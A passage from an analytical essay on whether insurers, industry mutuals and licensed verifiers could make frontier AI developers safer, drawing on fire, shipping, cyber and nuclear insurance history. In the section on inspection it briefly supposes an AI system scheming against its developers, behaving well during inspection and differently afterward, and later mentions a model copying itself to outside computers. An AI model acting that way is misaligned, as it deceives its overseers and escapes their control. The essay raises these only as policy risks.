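Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) explains why ordinary competition might not produce the same result. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals, and one that makes strict demands may lose customers. Both problems would shrink if the law required the insurance and insurers had to pool their money to offer it. The stock fire insurers got a similar benefit from fixing prices, which policyholders resented. Trout suggests that regulators could control premiums, or that AI developers could insure themselves through a mutual. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout also thinks that a specialized insurer for frontier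 developers is unlikely to form unless the government requires the insurance.

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes requiring developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would absorb recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme ones. Unlike Trout's mutual, which is meant for catastrophes, this pool would cover losses short of a catastrophe.

The most detailed plan for mutuals draws on shipping. British shipowners formed their first liability club in 1855, after a new law exposed them to claims that marine insurers did not want to cover. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) reports that twelve such clubs now cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million and jointly buy reinsurance up to $3.1 billion.

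Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, health care and human resources. AI vendors and the companies that use their systems would have to join if they were above a certain size, for example if they used AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Members would pay according to how widely they used AI and how well they managed it. Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could recover the money from a negligent member. For a $700 million claim, the sector's own pool might pay the first $50 million, all the pools together the next $450 million, and reinsurers the last $200 million.

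Compulsory membership stops careful companies from quitting the pool and leaving only careless ones in it, but it weakens the threat of expulsion. Factory Mutual could cancel a bad mill's policy, and the owner could go to a stock insurer. Afroze would let a pool suspend a member's cover, so lawmakers would have to decide whether that company must stop using AI or may carry on uninsured.

Afroze also sees companies' ability to do so much to change their own risk as an obstacle to conventional insurance. Factory Mutual depended on that ability, because its engineers were useful when owners could make their mills safer. The shipping precedent is better evidence that mutuals can pay large claims than that they prevent accidents. Afroze credits the shipping clubs with substantial improvements in safety at sea, but the figures are about how much the clubs cover.

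### Insurers withdraw

Most insurers were moving the other way in 2026. More than 60 insurance groups had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. By April, regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. Some insurers may never use the permission, and AIG said it had no current plans to.

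Some AI exclusions are very broad. W. R. Berkley's applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because a plaintiff alleges that AI was used. But insurers have some reason to be nervous. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that didn't mention AI and whose premiums didn't account for it.

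Specialists have begun to sell explicit AI cover in small amounts, with limits that CSIS puts at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a narrower product that pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. In June 2026, the insurer CFC added AI cover to seven of its products.

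These limits may suit a company with a customer-service chatbot, but they are tiny for a frontier developer. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, thirty times AIUC's maximum. OpenAI had reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million by October 2025.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether insurers can cover AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They noted that existing policies were already paying some AI claims, and they expected a specialist market to develop. The new products support their argument, but the coverage limits are low, so it is unclear how much risk that market can cover.

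Factory Mutual also refused many risks, but it told mill owners how to qualify. A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike, so it gives them no reason to improve their AI systems.

### Who should check AI systems?

CSIS makes four recommendations for bringing insurers back. It wants NIST to run a database of AI failures that combines anonymous voluntary reports, like those pilots file about near misses, with compulsory reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. State insurance commissioners would agree on how broad exclusions should be and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that would pay only after private insurers and the industry had paid their share. Governments would license independent verification organizations, which are private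 bodies that check AI systems against measurable standards.

The database has the clearest parallel at Factory Mutual. Atkinson identified broken lanterns as a major cause of fires by tabulating records of past losses, but AI insurers have few such records. CSIS notes that both AIUC's coalition and critics of insurance as a regulator support the idea of a database.

The licensed verifiers are more controversial. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and funded the CSIS report, and a member of Fathom co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Connecticut has authorized up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot that begins in July 2027, and companies that pass will be able to use the result as evidence in civil cases. An Ohio bill would go further and presume that a verified company is not liable for the harms the verifier checked for, unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the company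 intentionally misbehaved or misled the verifier. The bill was still in committee in early August 2026.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, who would have a reason to be lenient. It proposes mandatory insurance instead. An insurer also wants to keep its customers, but it loses money if it approves a dangerous system. CSIS attributes the objection to the law professor Gabriel Weil, who compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of securities shopped around for favorable ratings. CSIS answers that verifiers, unlike the rating agencies, would need a public license, and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. An insurer relying on their work would still have its own money at risk.

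The last part of that answer is true only if an insurer is involved. In Connecticut and Ohio, a company could get the legal benefit of verification without buying insurance. Manufacturers also paid UL, much as developers would pay verifiers. But the stock insurers who relied on UL's early tests would have paid for the fires if those tests had been too lenient.

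## Do the conditions that made it work hold for AI?

Few of the conditions that made Factory Mutual work hold for companies that build frontier AI models. A Massachusetts mill owner in the 1880s insured his building with a company he partly owned. The insurer's inspector could see most of what was likely to burn, a fire at one member's mill seldom spread to another's, and few owners could have paid for a new mill themselves.

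Scholars disagree about how much these differences matter. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that insurers will do little to make many AI systems safer. Cristian Trout thinks insurers could do a lot about catastrophic risks, but only if the government imposes a particular market structure. Trout works for AIUC. He states that the company did not fund his December 2025 article, which the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported. He still has a professional interest in AI insurance, although he recommends a mutual or an industry pool rather than a startup like AIUC.

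### When insurance reduces harm

Trout asks when an insurer's prevention work outweighs moral hazard. He reasons that insurance can help only if a company would take too little care without it, so he looks for causes of carelessness and asks whether an insurer could correct them.

One cause is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets runs a 1 percent risk each year of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the developer expects to lose only $50 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would be worth it for the public, but it would cost the developer twice what it saved. If the law made the developer buy $20 billion of cover, an insurer would have to charge at least $200 million a year. The safeguard would then pay for itself through a lower premium, but only if the insurer could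 tell that it worked.

Trout finds other causes in the AI industry. Developers are racing for market share. A developer that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its rivals, and an accident at one developer could ruin the reputation of all. The developer most willing to push ahead is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

He expects much less from insurance against small, frequent product failures, because customers already punish companies for those. His doubt applies to much of the AI insurance now on sale, because it covers failures of that kind.

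### Who owns the insurer

A factory owner knows more about his factory's dangers than a stock insurer does and may prefer not to disclose them. In a mutual, the other members share his losses and may know his business well enough to press him about those dangers. Trout, drawing on Henry Hansmann's 1985 study of insurance company ownership and other work, concludes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective regulators involve mutuals.

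Smith and Stutzer (1995), in *A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard*, found support in the industry's history for the view that mutuals arose to deal with moral hazard and with uncertainty about a whole group's losses. If nobody knows how often a new type of mill will burn, for example, a stock insurer has to guess a price and will probably guess high. A mutual can collect too much and return what it doesn't need. But a policy whose final cost depends on the group's losses appeals most to owners who expect few losses, so some of the mutuals' better record may again be a selection effect.

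Stock insurers also have some reason to prevent losses because, as the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* points out, they get most of the benefit of any reduction in risk once a customer has paid the premium. But the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that an insurer can lose that benefit at renewal. Suppose an insurer spends $30,000 on engineering advice that cuts a factory's expected losses from $50,000 a year to $40,000. It keeps the $10,000 saving for one year. Then a rival that spent nothing offers the factory a premium based on the lower figure, and the first insurer has to match it or lose the customer, having recovered only a third of its money. Trout cites studies, including one of housing insurance in Switzerland, that found more investment in prevention where an insurer had a monopoly.

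Abraham and Schwarcz are generally skeptical of insurers as regulators, but they accept that specialized insurers can be good at reducing losses. A mutual that covered every frontier developer would be specialized and would have no rival to undercut it at renewal.

The mutual's members would be rivals, though. Cotton mills also competed, but a mill that explained its sprinklers to an inspector gave away nothing that would help another mill sell cloth. An AI developer would have to show unreleased systems to people who worked for its competitors. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear utilities have done in similar programs, but utilities seldom compete as fiercely as AI developers do. Another safeguard he relies on is that no single member would control the board. That would protect the mutual against one careless developer, but it wouldn't help if five developers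 all preferred lenient rules.

### Whose loss it is

A mill owner who ignored the inspector risked his own mill. Much of the harm from AI would fall on people other than the developer, who pays for it only if legally liable. The Institute for Law & AI makes this objection to relying on insurance alone in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). A company that faces no liability has little reason to buy liability insurance, and an insurer has no claims to prevent.

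Even where liability exists, an insurer can reduce what it pays in claims without reducing harm. For example, an insurer that expects to pay $10 million in claims over an AI product could spend $1 million on a safeguard that halves the number of accidents, or $200,000 on a legal defense that halves the payouts. Either would reduce expected payouts by $5 million, so the legal defense is the better investment for the insurer, even though it prevents no accidents.

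Factory Mutual sent its members detailed accounts of large fires, but insurers that cover losses from hacking and data breaches can't always get such accounts of attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers whom these insurers supply after an attack sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, because plaintiffs might use the record in court. The insurers then lack the information they need to learn which safeguards work.

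Trout recommends strict liability, which would make a developer pay for specified harms whether or not it had been careless. This would leave less to dispute in court. It would also remove an incentive for a monopoly insurer to keep safety practices lax. In negligence cases, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry might save money by keeping that practice undemanding.

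The evidence for this remedy is mixed. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites workers' compensation. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers' engineers probably helped, but factories changed in many other ways over those decades. Comparisons of states with fault-based and no-fault systems for car accidents show no conclusive difference in accident rates. Trout takes this to mean that liability insurers control moral hazard about as well as first-party insurers. But careless drivers may be hurt themselves, which gives them a reason for caution that AI developers often lack.

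Strict liability would therefore answer much of the objection about lawyers, but only for harms that a court can trace to a developer. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, in which case no claim would reach the developer's insurer. Trout accepts that insurance works poorly for harms that are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to attribute. An AI insurer would have no financial reason to prevent harms for which nobody can sue, just as the Triangle factory's insurers had none to get its doors unlocked.

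### What an inspector can see

A Factory Mutual inspector could see an unenclosed belt hole or a missing fire door, but could not see how an overseer used the valves between visits. The engineers' findings also stayed true for years, because cotton and timber burned in 1900 much as they had in 1880. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that AI insurers will have either advantage, and their main evidence is again cyber insurance.

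Cyber insurers have mostly assessed customers through long questionnaires. A company may truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but have set it up badly. Since insurers can't measure such differences, they set most premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Two retailers with the same sales might pay the same premium even if one spent ten times as much on security. Closer inspection would help, but brokers and customers resist it, and an insurer that insists on it may lose the customer.

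Insurers also had little data, because the law didn't require companies to report most attacks. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's data and demand payment, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers, because the risks are more varied and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. They make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are public and may be frequent enough to give insurers useful data.

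In his reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout says that cyber insurers have improved: they now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require multi-factor authentication and software that watches computers for signs of attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also links the spread of multi-factor authentication to insurers' worries. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge these requirements but say that insurers often lack good evidence about which ones work best. Trout's reply still answers part of their objection, because an insurer that can't work out the right discount for a safeguard can refuse to cover companies without it, which is roughly what Atkinson did with sprinklers.

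Trout also defends crude pricing. If premiums rise with the scale of deployment, developers pay more to deploy more widely, which discourages rushing. This might slow a race between developers, but a tax on AI use would have a similar effect. Pricing by scale wouldn't reward a developer for making each system safer, and rewarding safer mills was the main point of Factory Mutual.

Trout's figures on cyber insurance are less persuasive. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, insurers' losses came to 32.4 percent of premiums, which he offers as evidence that insurers had priced catastrophic risk fairly well. But by his own standard, a figure below 40 percent suggests that they charged too much, and many policies excluded or limited catastrophic losses. The figure therefore shows that insurers protected themselves, but it doesn't show that their customers became safer. Trout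 attributes the later surge in claims to the pandemic, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the ransomware wave to 2019.

In one respect AI may be easier to inspect than a power plant, because testers can cheaply attack a working AI system and see what goes wrong. But the results go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, by the time a system was due for its next annual inspection, its successors could handle tasks eight times as long.

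Quarterly tests like those in AIUC-1 are a reasonable check on a refund chatbot but a much weaker one on a frontier developer, whose worst accident might involve an ability nobody had thought to test. Trout also assumes that AI systems are not scheming against their developers. A scheming system might behave well during an inspection and differently afterward. Trout fairly replies that a government agency would struggle with the same problems, but that doesn't make the insurer's inspection more reliable.

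### Many small fires or one disaster

Pooling works best when an insurer has many members whose losses are independent. Suppose, to invent a simple case, that each of 1,000 mills has a 1 percent chance per year of a $100,000 fire. The pool expects ten fires and $1 million of losses a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $100,000 ≈ $0.31 million

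A year with double the expected losses would occur about once in three centuries. The pool can therefore charge a fairly steady premium and keep a modest reserve.

Now suppose that each of five AI developers has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $20 billion loss. The pool's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but in about 95 years out of 100 it loses nothing, and a single event costs as much as twenty years of expected losses. The standard deviation of the annual loss is about $4.4 billion, more than four times the expected loss. If the members paid in $1 billion a year from the start, there would be about a 40 percent chance of such an event in the first ten years, when the fund would hold at most half the money it needed. The members or somebody else would have to supply the rest.

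A larger membership doesn't solve the problem if losses are correlated. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers of AI models account for over 80 percent of deployments. If the 1,000 mills were instead 1,000 companies that use AI, with the same average losses, and the three providers had equal shares, about 270 companies would depend on each provider. A defect in one provider's models that cost each of those companies $100,000 would cause $27 million in losses at once, equal to 27 years of expected losses.

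Factory Mutual avoided correlated losses by staying out of crowded city districts. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers do something similar for now by excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This would keep the insurers solvent but leave their customers without cover for a failure that affects them all.

Trout concedes that pooling does little for rare disasters. He wants insurers involved because an insurer that might owe billions has to study the danger beforehand, monitor its customers and demand safeguards. With small losses, it can learn by paying claims for a few years. Insurance insiders told him that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. His argument doesn't depend on losses being independent, but it does require someone with enough capital to accept the risk.

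### Companies that can insure themselves

The threat of cancellation worked on mill owners because they needed insurance, but some AI companies don't. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for any one company, and he judges that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb a loss of that size. In 2025 he thought such a loss would bankrupt several smaller developers and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both grown rapidly since.

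A law that simply required insurance might change little, because a large company can buy it from a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. The parent ultimately bears the captive's losses and controls the people who would have to enforce the captive's rules. Google and Microsoft already use captives for other risks.

Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy the insurance, and it would cover only named catastrophes, including ones that insurers usually exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure and biological attacks. Each policy would cover roughly $2 billion or more, and captives would not qualify. He thinks a broad mandate, with perhaps $100 million of cover for many AI companies, would do little good because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, put little work into each policy and wait for claims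 before working out what to charge.

Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might cover several hundred million dollars at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. He would use this shortage to push developers into forming a mutual. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

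The ban on captives answers the objection about self-insurance, but only if the government will enforce it. Expulsion would be hard to use as a threat, as in Afroze's compulsory pools. A developer dropped by the only insurer allowed to cover it would have to stop work, and Trout himself says that a complete halt to AI development for lack of insurance would be a pyrrhic victory. Antitrust law would also keep the mutual from excluding a developer arbitrarily. Developers would have much less reason to meet the insurer's demands if they believed that the government would always find them cover.

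### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear power is the best available test of whether insurers can work with few customers and rare disasters. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. It required operators to carry liability insurance, shifted legal responsibility for accidents onto them, and provided government backing for losses above the private cover. Insurers pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which has a monopoly on some of the required insurance.

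ANI is a stock insurer, but its methods resemble Factory Mutual's. It keeps nuclear engineers on its permanent staff and inspects plants regularly. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, it also shares its reports and recommendations with the operators. Its inspectors give each plant an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium.

Some evidence suggests that the inspectors can recognize a dangerous plant. Trout reports that ANI's ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. Insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas a 1975 government study had estimated once in 20,000.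 For 100 reactors, the insurers' rate means one accident every four years, and the government's means one every 200 years. A 1992 analysis of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. But the insurers may have been cautious rather than well informed, because they usually charge extra when unsure of a risk.

ANI's record is evidence that insurers can inspect for rare disasters and price them, but it is weaker evidence that insurers prevent them. Trout partly credits insurers with a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants, but federal regulators and INPO were inspecting the same plants. The industry created INPO after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when insurers had already been covering reactors for two decades.

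INPO's history gives more support to the idea of a mutual. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual, requires its members to belong to INPO. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Atkinson could cancel a mill's policy, but he had no comparable power over its management.

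Nuclear insurers also had advantages that AI insurers would lack at first. The government licensed every reactor, and designs changed slowly enough for an inspector to become an expert in them. Insurers also took on only part of the risk. Adjusted for inflation, ANI's maximum cover has not grown substantially since 1957.

### Losses too large for any insurer

A $2 billion policy would cover a tenth of the $20 billion loss in the earlier example, and some AI disasters could be far larger. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company would have no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster became.

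Trout and colleagues suggest adding catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, and government backstops. Both would help pay victims, but a free backstop could make developers less careful because taxpayers would bear the largest losses. Trout has proposed that the government charge developers a premium based on their risk, which would work like a tax on dangerous activity. But whoever set the premium would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, without ANI's decades of experience.

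Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover human extinction. He argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of the largest ones, to the extent that the two share causes. For instance, a safeguard that stops a model from copying itself to outside computers might reduce both risks. But the argument gives an insurer no reason to pay for a precaution that would help only in a disaster beyond its policy limit.
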